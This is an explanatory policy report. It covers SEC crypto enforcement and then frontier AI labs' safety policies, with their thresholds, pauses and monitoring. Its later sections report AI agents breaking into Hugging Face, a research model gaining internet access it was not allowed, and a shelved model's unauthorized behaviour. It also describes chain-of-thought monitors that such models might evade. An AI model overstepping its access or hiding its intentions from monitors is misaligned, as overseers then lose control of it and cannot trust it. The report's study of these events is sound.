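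Improvisation also made the political change more abrupt. The SEC could drop a lawsuit with a vote and a short filing that the defendant would readily sign. Repealing a formal rule would have required the agency to publish a proposal, consider comments and give reasons that a court could review, which commonly takes a year or more. In January 2025, it took three days to rescind an informal accounting bulletin that had discouraged banks from holding customers' crypto. If the SEC had adopted registration rules in 2022, firms would have had to follow them through most of 2025, even under leaders who disliked them.

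A formal rule can also be overturned quickly. In November 2024, a Texas court struck down an SEC rule that had widened the definition of a securities dealer, and the SEC's new leadership dropped the appeal. A rule with weak legal support would not have protected the policy for long, though a law like the GENIUS Act probably would have.

The flood plain example also fits the industry's behavior. Crypto firms kept growing while the SEC's warnings remained general, and by the time it sued the largest of them, they had millions of customers and substantial money to spend on politics. According to Fortune (2026), the industry had nearly $200 million to spend on the 2026 midterm elections. A rule with a workable way to register, issued five years earlier, would have applied to a smaller industry with less to lose by complying.

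### What dismissal could not undo

LBRY, the video-sharing company, announced in October 2023 that it was closing, with debts to the SEC, its lawyers and a private lender that it could not pay. Defending the case had done it much more damage than the final penalty, which was only about $112,000. The founders received a clear statement about their token only after the company was gone, when the SEC named LBRY Credits as a digital commodity less than three years after the closure announcement. The new classification does not prove that the original judgment was wrong, since the company could have sold a commodity under an investment contract.

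The SEC's reversal also came too late for most firms that had settled, while firms still fighting their cases in 2025 without a final judgment did best. Kraken had already paid $30 million and closed its staking service when the 2026 interpretation treated the kinds of staking it described as outside securities law. Ripple and the SEC tried to reduce Ripple's $125 million penalty, but Torres twice refused to approve the change. Both sides dropped their appeals in August 2025, and the penalty stood.

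Investors also lost money. XRP fell by more than half within about a week of the 2020 lawsuit. Coinbase and other US exchanges suspended trading in it the following month, and Coinbase resumed only after the 2023 ruling. People who sold in the panic could not recover their losses when the price later rose.

Part of the retreat will be difficult to undo. The SEC dismissed the Coinbase and Binance cases "with prejudice", which means that a future commission cannot bring the same claims. A future commission could still sue over later conduct, and states can still apply their own laws. Oregon's attorney general sued Coinbase in April 2025, within two months of the federal dismissal. Firms the SEC has stopped pursuing may therefore face state lawsuits based on similar legal theories, unless Congress or the SEC's proposed rules override state law.

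### Verdict on the three tests

The SEC's enforcement was proportionate where it stopped an identifiable loss. In the Telegram case, it acted before the tokens reached the public, and investors recovered most of their money. The registration cases against exchanges were harder to justify. Customers did lack information about the tokens they bought, but the SEC sought to make exchanges register without providing a form of registration they could realistically use. An SEC victory might have forced Coinbase to stop trading many tokens. The SEC then retreated too far, dropping its allegations about Binance's treatment of customers along with its disputed legal theory about tokens.

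The SEC's main failure was that its threats lacked credibility. Firms could believe in 2017 that it would pursue some token sales, and it did. But they could not tell which tokens or services it would pursue, and after 2022 the largest firms had good reason to spend money on lawyers and elections instead of compliance. The 2025 dismissals rewarded the firms that did so. Any future SEC chair who threatens to sue crypto firms will have to persuade them that the case will outlast the next election.

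The US could easily reverse its enforcement policy for defendants with open cases, but doing so was nearly impossible for those whose cases had ended. MiCA is slower to change because EU institutions must agree on any amendment, but firms that comply with it are less likely to find out years later that they need not have closed. The new US interpretation has made the law clearer but not much more stable, so a business built on it still depends partly on who wins the next presidential election.

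## How AI laboratories wrote their responses in advance, 2023 to May 2025

Between September 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a frontier safety policy, though no law required it. Each policy names the abilities that would make a model dangerous, the tests meant to detect them, and the safeguards the company must have in place if those abilities are found. All three companies have since replaced their first versions, but the later ones kept the basic design, and lawmakers in California and the European Union drew on it.

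### Why people who disagreed could make the same promise

In 2023, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, worked with several outside advisers to develop the idea that AI developers should commit to safeguards in advance. It asked developers which abilities they would be unprepared to handle safely if their models turned out to have them. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped with the early work, described the resulting promises as if-then commitments in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay releasing or even developing the model until they are.

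The promise appeals to people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that a year of testing costs $2 million and strong safeguards cost $100 million. Someone who sees a 2 percent chance of a dangerous model next year expects the promise to cost $4 million. Someone who sees a 90 percent chance expects it to cost $92 million, but also expects a danger that justifies the expense. Both can accept the promise, but they still have to agree on whether a particular model has capability X, which may be just as hard as agreeing on when a model will have it.

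Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, describes a second benefit, which he says he has seen inside companies. Managers tend to see security and safety staff as useful but remote from the main business. Once a company has promised not to release a model without certain safeguards, a shortage of these staff could delay its next product, so it hires them earlier. Painter directs METR's policy work, so he is hardly neutral, but Anthropic has also said that its policy forced several teams to hire much faster.

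### Choosing which abilities count

Karnofsky calls the abilities that set off such a commitment tripwires. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six:

- advising a non-expert on how to make and release a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon;
- helping a state program with moderate resources to deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind;
- making professional persuasion much more cost-effective, for example in votes changed per dollar;
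- greatly strengthening the cyber operations of a state program with moderate resources;
- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable, previously unknown software flaws;
- automating or greatly accelerating AI research itself.

He looked for abilities that might appear fairly soon and that had a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or at least a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion. The safeguards against them also had to be difficult to prepare, since a developer can adopt an easy one as soon as a risk seems plausible. These conditions exclude many harmful abilities. Great skill at fraud, for example, might not qualify, because banks would probably improve their fraud detection after the first incidents, before the losses became enormous.

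Karnofsky presented the list as a starting point for debate. When he wrote it, nobody had published an in-depth analysis of how any of these abilities would lead to a catastrophe, and the companies had not explained how they chose their thresholds. He defended their haste, arguing that proper research might take years while the models kept improving.

### How the first policies worked

Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) first. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. Google DeepMind (2024) described its framework as exploratory and hoped to have it fully working by early 2025.

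| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Deliberate misuse, especially for biological weapons; models that copy themselves and survive unaided | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Autonomy; biological weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research |
| How often to test | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | Every twofold increase, and after major breakthroughs | Every sixfold increase, and every three months of fine-tuning |
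| Safeguards for each threshold | Set in advance for the next level | Set as a limit on the risk that remains | Chosen when the time comes |
| Final decision | Board approves changes to the policy; a named officer oversees compliance | Chief executive or a delegate; board can reverse | Not stated |
| If safeguards are late | Pause training or delay release | No release, or no further development | Put on hold, or add other protocols |

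Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. It classed its best model at the time as ASL-2 and described the next level, ASL-3. It promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. Anthropic had to write rules for models that nobody had built, whereas the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist.

The three companies set similar thresholds for biological weapons. Anthropic would act if a model would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm", compared with what people could learn from search engines and textbooks. OpenAI's "high" level included "meaningfully improved assistance" that let anyone with basic training create a threat. Google DeepMind's level covered models capable of "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats". Each company could decide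 for itself what was substantial, meaningful or significant. Anthropic set a more exact threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive unaided, which was a 50 percent success rate on a list of tasks.

The most convincing test for biological weapons would give one group of novices a model and another only a search engine, and see which could build a weapon, but nobody can run that experiment safely. Researchers can substitute a harmless organism that is about as difficult to work with, but such trials are slow and expensive, so in 2024 most testers asked models questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to be much use to a terrorist, but a good score is weak evidence of danger, because answering questions is much easier than guiding someone through months of laboratory work. Karnofsky therefore wanted each tripwire to have a "limit eval",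 the hardest practical test. If a model passed that too, the developer should assume it might well have the dangerous ability.

Tests also have to give a warning before the model becomes dangerous. Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, roughly the computing power needed to reach a given ability without later improvements in training methods. It aimed for tests that a model would pass at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it became dangerous. Suppose a model passes the tests from 100 units and becomes dangerous at 600. In the worst case, testers examine it at 99 units, find nothing, and test again only when its effective compute has quadrupled to 396. The model then passes, and its effective compute can still grow by about half before it becomes dangerous.

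Google DeepMind planned the same sixfold buffer but also a sixfold interval between tests. Testers who found nothing at 99 units might not look again until 594, with almost no buffer left. OpenAI planned to test most often but relied on forecasts instead of a numerical buffer. All these plans depend on dangerous abilities growing fairly smoothly with effective compute and on testers being able to bring them out.

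Once a model reached a threshold, the company had to guard against misuse and theft. Users can sometimes get forbidden help from a model with a jailbreak, a pattern of prompts that bypasses its restrictions. A thief who copies the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can completely undo its training to refuse requests. At ASL-3, Anthropic promised security that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to defeat and that states could defeat only at significant expense. It would release an ASL-3 model only after leading experts had spent dozens of hours on each topic trying and failing to get the model to help cause a catastrophe.

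OpenAI scored each model before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model scored "high" if safeguards reduced the remaining risk to "medium", perhaps by limiting access to trusted customers. It would stop developing a model scored "critical" unless safeguards reduced the risk to "high". Google DeepMind listed several levels of security and of protection against misuse but did not say which level each threshold required. One critic titled a response *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*.

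The companies also differed on who would declare a threshold met. At OpenAI, a technical team would report every month to a Safety Advisory Group, which would send its recommendation to the chief executive. The chief executive could decide without the group, and the board could overrule the decision. Anthropic appointed a Responsible Scaling Officer, who reported to its board and to a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board had to consult the Trust before changing the policy.

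Anthropic gave the most detailed instructions for a delay. If a test showed danger before the safeguards were ready, staff would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, they would write better tests and update the policy before resuming training. If the danger really was close, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed the next level, they would lock down its weights at once, and the chief executive and head of security would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

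### The Seoul commitments and METR's comparison

In May 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish policies of this kind, among them Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The UK government announced that, before the next summit in Paris in February 2025, each company would state which risks it considered intolerable, taking advice from its home government where appropriate. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* quotes the strongest clause, a promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risks below the thresholds. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 countries agreed in a separate statement to work on shared thresholds.

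The agreement gave companies a deadline and spread the practice well beyond the three that had started it. A developer who expects rivals to stop at the same point has less to lose by stopping. But the agreement was voluntary, and each company still chose its own thresholds.

Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) counted twelve published policies, so at least eight signatories had apparently published nothing ten months after the deadline. All twelve policies describe safeguards against misuse, some form of oversight and a way to update the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Six companies, including the three pioneers, commit to both kinds of halt, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, commits to neither.

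METR advises many of these companies, but anyone can check its counts against the published texts. A shared element can also take very different forms. xAI, for example, requires its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The limit is exact, but xAI uses its own questions, and the test measures how well a model refuses rather than what it knows. The limit would therefore not apply if someone stole the model and removed its refusals.

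The policies METR compared differ on which dangers have a threshold. Most cover biological weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic's policy at that time had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, only a promise to keep investigating and to decide later what safeguards such abilities would need.

### Claude Opus 4 and a threshold nobody could rule out

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time in May 2025, when it released the model Claude Opus 4. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the fourth published version, had taken effect eight days earlier. The relevant threshold was now a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

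Anthropic had judged its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below this threshold. But that model had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons, so staff began preparing the stronger safeguards for the next release. Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better on several of these tests, and some outside testers said its behavior was different in kind from that of any model they had examined. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had not determined whether the model crossed the threshold but could no longer rule it out. Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under the old ASL-2 safeguards because it had improved much less.

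Anthropic's public announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, presents the decision as a precaution that the policy allowed. But it also states that the policy requires the stronger safeguards unless the company has determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. On that reading, Anthropic had little choice but to apply them unless it delayed the release until it knew more.

A trigger of this kind puts the burden of proof on the developer, so it goes off earlier and more often than one that requires proof of danger. Whether that is worthwhile depends mainly on how much harm a false alarm does. Anthropic could add filters to a model and still sell it, and it said it might remove them if further tests showed the model was below the threshold. In the break-even model, a mistaken restriction did little harm per day, so even a small chance of real danger could justify it. The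 calculation would be much harder if the safeguards were not ready and the developer had to stop a release.

An early trigger also becomes less informative as models improve. Once every new model does well on the available tests, the developer can no longer rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, so the safeguards stay on permanently. Outsiders then cannot tell a slightly worrying model from an extremely dangerous one unless someone devises harder tests.

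#### What Anthropic added, and what it cost

The main protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check what users type and what Claude Opus 4 writes and block certain harmful exchanges. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless conversations. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get past a model's defenses and would let someone get help over many conversations. It did not try to block every fact, since anyone can look up the formula of a nerve gas. It also paid outside researchers to find jailbreaks and planned to fix new ones within days or weeks.

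To prevent theft of its model weights, Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls. An employee who wanted access to the weights now needed a second person's approval. The company also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Weight files are large, so a strict limit makes theft slow enough to notice. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte would take more than eleven days to copy. About 5.2 percent of Anthropic's staff worked on security or related jobs, just above the 5 percent minimum the company had expected to need.

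The classifiers' main drawbacks for users were mistaken refusals and some extra computing. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate questions, but expected this to affect only a narrow range of traffic. Vetted organizations could apply for exemptions, which helps an established laboratory more than a student or a small start-up. Anthropic called the additional computing "moderate". A commenter in *Claude 4 You*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, put it at about 4 percent and possibly 10 percent, compared with 20 percent in an earlier research version.

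The measure was narrow for a danger that could kill thousands of people, and customers could still use the model for nearly everything else. It also showed that Anthropic would carry out the "then" part of its promise when the safeguards were ready. It did not test whether Anthropic would delay a valuable product if the safeguards were late, which is what skeptics doubt most.

### What critics say, and how defenders reply

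Many critics first objected to the policies' vague wording. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, which assessed the first Anthropic and OpenAI policies, noted that reasonable people would disagree about what counts as a "substantial increase" in risk. Since safeguards cost money, a company could use this ambiguity to avoid them. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's document but thought it depended on the company honoring its spirit and set the "critical" thresholds too high. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wanted companies to state the risk as a number, and its *Responsible Scaling* gives the example of a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe caused by AI.

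A number like that would be clearer, but nobody can measure such a small chance of an event that has never happened. The Federation also warned that companies might tick boxes on outdated measures instead of using their judgment. Karnofsky replies that vague thresholds were good enough for early models, which fell short of them on almost any reading, but that defense stops working as models improve. The vague wording mattered less for Claude Opus 4 than it might have, because Anthropic chose to apply safeguards when in doubt. A company under more commercial pressure could read the same wording as not requiring them.

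Tests may also fall behind the models. A model can appear harmless because testers asked the wrong questions or lacked the right tools, and it can appear dangerous because it has memorized the answers. Painter gives the example of METR, which spent months devising AI research tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. By early 2025, models already did about as well on them as people did in their first two hours. He expected that developers would soon find it hard to argue that a model was safe because it failed some task. They would instead have to show that their safeguards worked, or use other triggers, such as incident reports or how much their own researchers used the models.

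The company that wants to release a model also decides whether it is too dangerous, which is a conflict of interest. NIH had a similar conflict when it both funded pathogen research and chose which projects to send for review. AI developers have more money at stake, and a rival may be about to release something similar. To address this, the policies provide for boards, outside testers and published results, and OpenAI promised independent audits in the first version of its policy. These safeguards help only if someone with the necessary skills examines the evidence. Painter worried that companies would publish detailed test results that no outside expert read closely, and he wanted researchers to review the results as they review scientific papers.

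The Federation of American Scientists thought that the laboratories' policies did more good than harm, because they committed companies to costly steps that nobody had required, but warned that they could make governments feel less need to act. Voluntary policies also do not constrain developers that never adopt them.

Companies could also rewrite their promises. OpenAI's chief executive could approve changes to its framework, though the board could reverse them. Anthropic needed its board's approval and had to publish a change before applying it, but its policy set no minimum notice. In 2023, Anthropic had promised that even states could steal an ASL-3 model only at significant expense. The version in force in May 2025 did not promise protection against state hackers who targeted the company specifically, or against employees who could get access to systems that handle the weights. That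 month, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published in the newsletter Obsolete, criticized the company for changing what it had promised.

Defenders reply that a policy written before anyone understood the danger should change as people learn more. None of the three original texts lasted two years. Anthropic replaced its policy in October 2024, Google DeepMind in February 2025 (AGORA, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, 2025), and OpenAI in April 2025, with version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*. Kydland and Prescott's suggested two-year delay would have been too long here, but a delay of perhaps a few months would have stopped a company from lowering a threshold just as a model reached it.

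The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* offers a way to check for such drift. It asks what thresholds people would have written in 2020 and argues that models have since met or nearly met them all, so companies should pause until safety researchers agree on safeguards. Some of those thresholds might have been bad guesses about what would be dangerous. Still, a developer that keeps finding its old thresholds too cautious should explain what it has learned, not just say that its models have improved.

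Some of the promised security may be impossible. Painter thinks that if a model could automate AI research, its developer might need to protect it against theft by a determined state. Experts disagree about whether any company can do this. It would be especially hard for small firms, and Painter cites one with about 30 employees that might have to assign all of them to security. Google DeepMind admitted in its first framework that its highest level of protection against misuse was still an open research problem.

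A company that cannot meet its own standard has to stop, break its promise or change the standard. If rivals continue, stopping may not make the world safer. METR's original proposal therefore included an escape clause. A developer that believed the overall danger was already intolerable, and that stopping would make it worse, could continue if it alerted the authorities, called for government intervention and told the public why. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a narrower exception for an emergency such as a rogue state racing toward catastrophe. Painter said in 2025 that companies still needed to work out what the escape clause would require of them, including what would count as calling for intervention. Until they do, a developer could invoke it whenever a competitor pulls ahead.

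## What the laboratories did when the thresholds came near, 2025 to 2026

As their models became more capable, OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their safety policies to take account of careless rivals, and Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause. In 2026, both companies also held back models, and OpenAI halted training twice. Comparing these decisions with the written policies shows how far the promises governed what managers did.

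### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "high" level if it significantly worsens an existing danger, and the "critical" level if it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI promised not to release a high-level model without adequate safeguards. If a model became critical, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified the safeguards it needed.

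The exception applies when another developer builds or releases a high or critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that kind of ability, but it must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival.

Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism. The conditions narrow it, since OpenAI cannot invoke it merely because it fears that a rival will be careless. But OpenAI only has to keep its safeguards stronger than the careless rival's. If every developer adopted the same exception, the others could lower their safeguards to just above those of the most reckless one. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions.

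Anthropic included a looser exception in a footnote to its May 2025 policy. It could lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed a threshold without equivalent protection, or was about to, so it could act on a forecast. Anthropic reasoned that its contribution to the danger would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government to regulate.

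### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

In its original policy, Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The May 2025 version kept a similar promise for cases where Anthropic had a model that needed ASL-3 security against theft but could not yet provide it. If another model in training became equally capable, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

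Even then, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve quicker substitutes that gave the same level of assurance. Anthropic expected that it would rarely have to go further and withdraw a model or delete its weights.

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy took effect on February 24, 2026, and contains no general promise to pause. It lists the safeguards Anthropic will provide regardless of what its competitors do, along with more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

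| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause training if a model needs security that is not ready | Delay promised in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
| A model that could double the pace of AI progress | Security against theft by states, at minimum | Such security recommended to the industry; Anthropic promises research toward it |
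| A model that could help novices make known biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold, but a promise to consider limited or gradual release | No threshold |
| Public reporting | Summaries of test results with each release | Reports on the risks of all released models every three to six months |

The largest change concerns models that could double the pace of AI progress. Both versions of Anthropic's policy define this threshold in nearly the same way, as two years of progress at the average rate of 2018 to 2024 compressed into one. In 2025, Anthropic required itself to protect such a model against theft by a state. In 2026, it moved that protection to its list of measures for the industry. It promised that it would itself run "moonshot" research projects on security, keep complete records of its AI development and get an outside review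 of its risk report.

Anthropic still promises to delay a model that reaches this threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained the risk of catastrophe. Neither condition covers a close race against a single careless rival, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met, which makes it hard for outsiders to hold the company to its promise.

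### Anthropic's reasons, and its critics

Anthropic describes a collective action problem in which one developer pauses to build safeguards while others continue without them. The developers with the weakest protections then set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost reports that, in a statement to Business Insider, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

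Whether the reasoning is right depends on how rivals respond to a pause. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic's next model would add 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and its rivals' models would add 5. If the rivals carry on as before, a pause by Anthropic cuts the total from 6 points to 5. The pause increases the total only if it leads the rivals' models to add more than 1 extra point, perhaps because they no longer have a careful competitor to match. If it persuades even one large rival to stop as well, the total falls by much more than 1 point. Anthropic considers it plausible that a pause would increase the risk, but its policy contains no estimate of either effect on rivals.

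Critics replied that a promise had never been binding if it could be withdrawn when it was close to taking effect. The timing partly supports them. On February 10, two weeks before version 3, Anthropic had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its best model could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and that ruling this out required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing that threshold would not have forced a pause, because Anthropic already had ASL-3 security and needed only to make a written case that it had controlled the risks from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend). But the next threshold required protection against states.

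Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now rely on arguments it found reasonable. He acknowledged that the policy had led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own and that Anthropic had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place, but he complained that Anthropic had changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

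People outside Anthropic had understood the promise in very different ways. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on LessWrong, concedes that readers could easily think the company had tied itself to the mast, as Ulysses did to resist the Sirens, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One critic replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the company had done exactly that. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, said he had never believed in the policy. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's article, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, then argued about how anyone could verify Yudkowsky's claim.

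Anthropic's defenders reply that the company changed the policy openly, explained why, and had always said it would revise the document. They add that Anthropic had never refused to make a pause that the policy required. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organization GovAI, argue that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow. They also worry that other developers will weaken their own policies in response.

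These replies answer a charge of dishonesty better than a charge of unreliability. Kydland and Prescott argue that a commitment is valuable because of what people do when they believe it. A rival that might have matched Anthropic's promise, or a legislator who saw it as a reason to wait, can no longer rely on that promise. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it. Every developer has that freedom, so outsiders cannot infer from it when Anthropic would pause.

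Anthropic added some procedural requirements in place of the old rule. If it goes ahead with a model despite high overall danger, mainly because rivals pose similar risks, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. It must also seek outside review when a report covers a model able to double the pace of AI progress and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. A revision in late April let the Trust request outside reviews and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. By July 8, Anthropic had revised version 3 four times, reaching version 3.4.

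### Mythos Preview and a missing threshold

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations that defend software and networks, through a program called Project Glasswing. Such a program gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally capable model.

No capability threshold in Anthropic's policy required this limit. Version 3 has thresholds for known biological and chemical weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Karnofsky had foreseen the danger in 2024, when he put the discovery of valuable, previously unknown software flaws on his list of tripwires.

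The older policy came closer to requiring such a limit. In 2025, Anthropic had promised to consider "tiered access controls or phased deployments" for models with advanced cyber abilities, and Project Glasswing fits that description well. But Anthropic had promised only to consider these measures, so the decision was left to its managers. They imposed a stricter limit than the policy required, two months before the government's export-control order, and accepted losing most potential customers for the model.

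The decision is evidence of caution at Anthropic, but also exposes a gap in the policy. Someone who had studied version 3 in March could not have predicted the limit. Different managers could have sold the same model to everyone without crossing a written threshold for cyberattacks.

### OpenAI's critical threshold and the August pause

OpenAI had a threshold for cyberattacks. A model would reach the critical level if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached that level.

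OpenAI's first restrictions that summer were instead a response to failures during internal use. The company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), dated July 20, describes a model built to work on long tasks. The small number of employees who used it saw kinds of failure that pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused their access and used the failures to design new tests.

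On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It did so because its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July, and because preliminary evidence suggested that an upcoming model called Astra might have critical cyberattack capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold while staff tried smaller ones.

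After deciding on August 7 that Astra might be critical, OpenAI extended its monitoring to every use of the model with software tools and applied its strictest security rules to work on Astra. Much of that work stopped until staff could move it to safer systems. But some training and testing continued, although the framework called for a halt to development of a critical model until OpenAI had specified the necessary safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

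In its defense, OpenAI had found only that Astra might be critical, and a company may reasonably treat a possibility differently from a finding. OpenAI had also written new security requirements for Astra, which might count as the missing safeguards. Both defenses depend on OpenAI's own reading of its promise. Anthropic had avoided the problem of how to treat a possibility with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, because its policy treated doubt as enough to require safeguards.

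*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11. At the time, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was discussing a pause coordinated with rivals. Siddiqui adds that the company was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company with such a shortage may lose less by slowing its training, since it can use some of the spare capacity for customers. The August pause is therefore weaker evidence of how much revenue OpenAI would give up for safety, though the shortage doesn't show that the safety concerns were insincere.

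#### A pause that left a rule behind

The two-week pause ended after OpenAI strengthened its research systems, attacked them in tests and extended its monitoring. It had not published a standard that this work had to meet before training could resume, and no outside body had to approve the restart.

The new monitoring came with a rule that works much more like a trigger. The system is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the rule as covering both training runs and tests. Under this rule, uncertainty should lead to a pause, which it did not do in OpenAI's decision about Astra.

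The monitoring uses about 20 percent of the computing power of the work it covers, and OpenAI says it will not pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The monitoring could miss some problems because part of it examines a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out as it works, which does not always reflect what drives the model's behavior. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions. The system also checks what models do and some of their internal activity.

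### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 20, OpenAI again halted training and testing of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. The company had announced the first pause only 33 days earlier. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the improvements made since July had proved insufficient.

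The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that reviewers received it three minutes later. Detection was thus well within the new limits, although containment had failed. OpenAI decided to begin a new training run with more alignment work instead of restarting the affected one, and warned that it might pause again. The halt did not affect ChatGPT or other public services.

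OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). As in August, the company had set a condition that only it could assess. It resumed on October 1, after 11 days.

During this second pause, on September 28, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The new version was more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against unauthorized behavior.

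Jain did not name a threshold in the framework or explain what the bar was, but the framework could support the decision. If a model is highly capable in one of the dangerous areas and can also carry out long tasks unaided, staff must write a report on safeguards against misalignment. According to OpenAI, evidence that such safeguards work can include the model showing few signs of deception. The Safety Advisory Group could have found the safeguards inadequate and recommended against release. But company leaders would still have made the final decision, and OpenAI's public explanation suggests they relied on their judgment of the test results rather than on a rule.

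A fixed threshold would be hard to write for this kind of problem. Tests of dangerous ability measure what a model can do, but GPT-6.1 Astra's problem was what it tended to do without permission. A model can behave worse than its predecessor without being better at making a weapon. The case for discretion is therefore stronger for this kind of behaviour than for weapons, but OpenAI could still have published in advance which tests a model must pass and who may waive them.

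### From pauses to standing procedures

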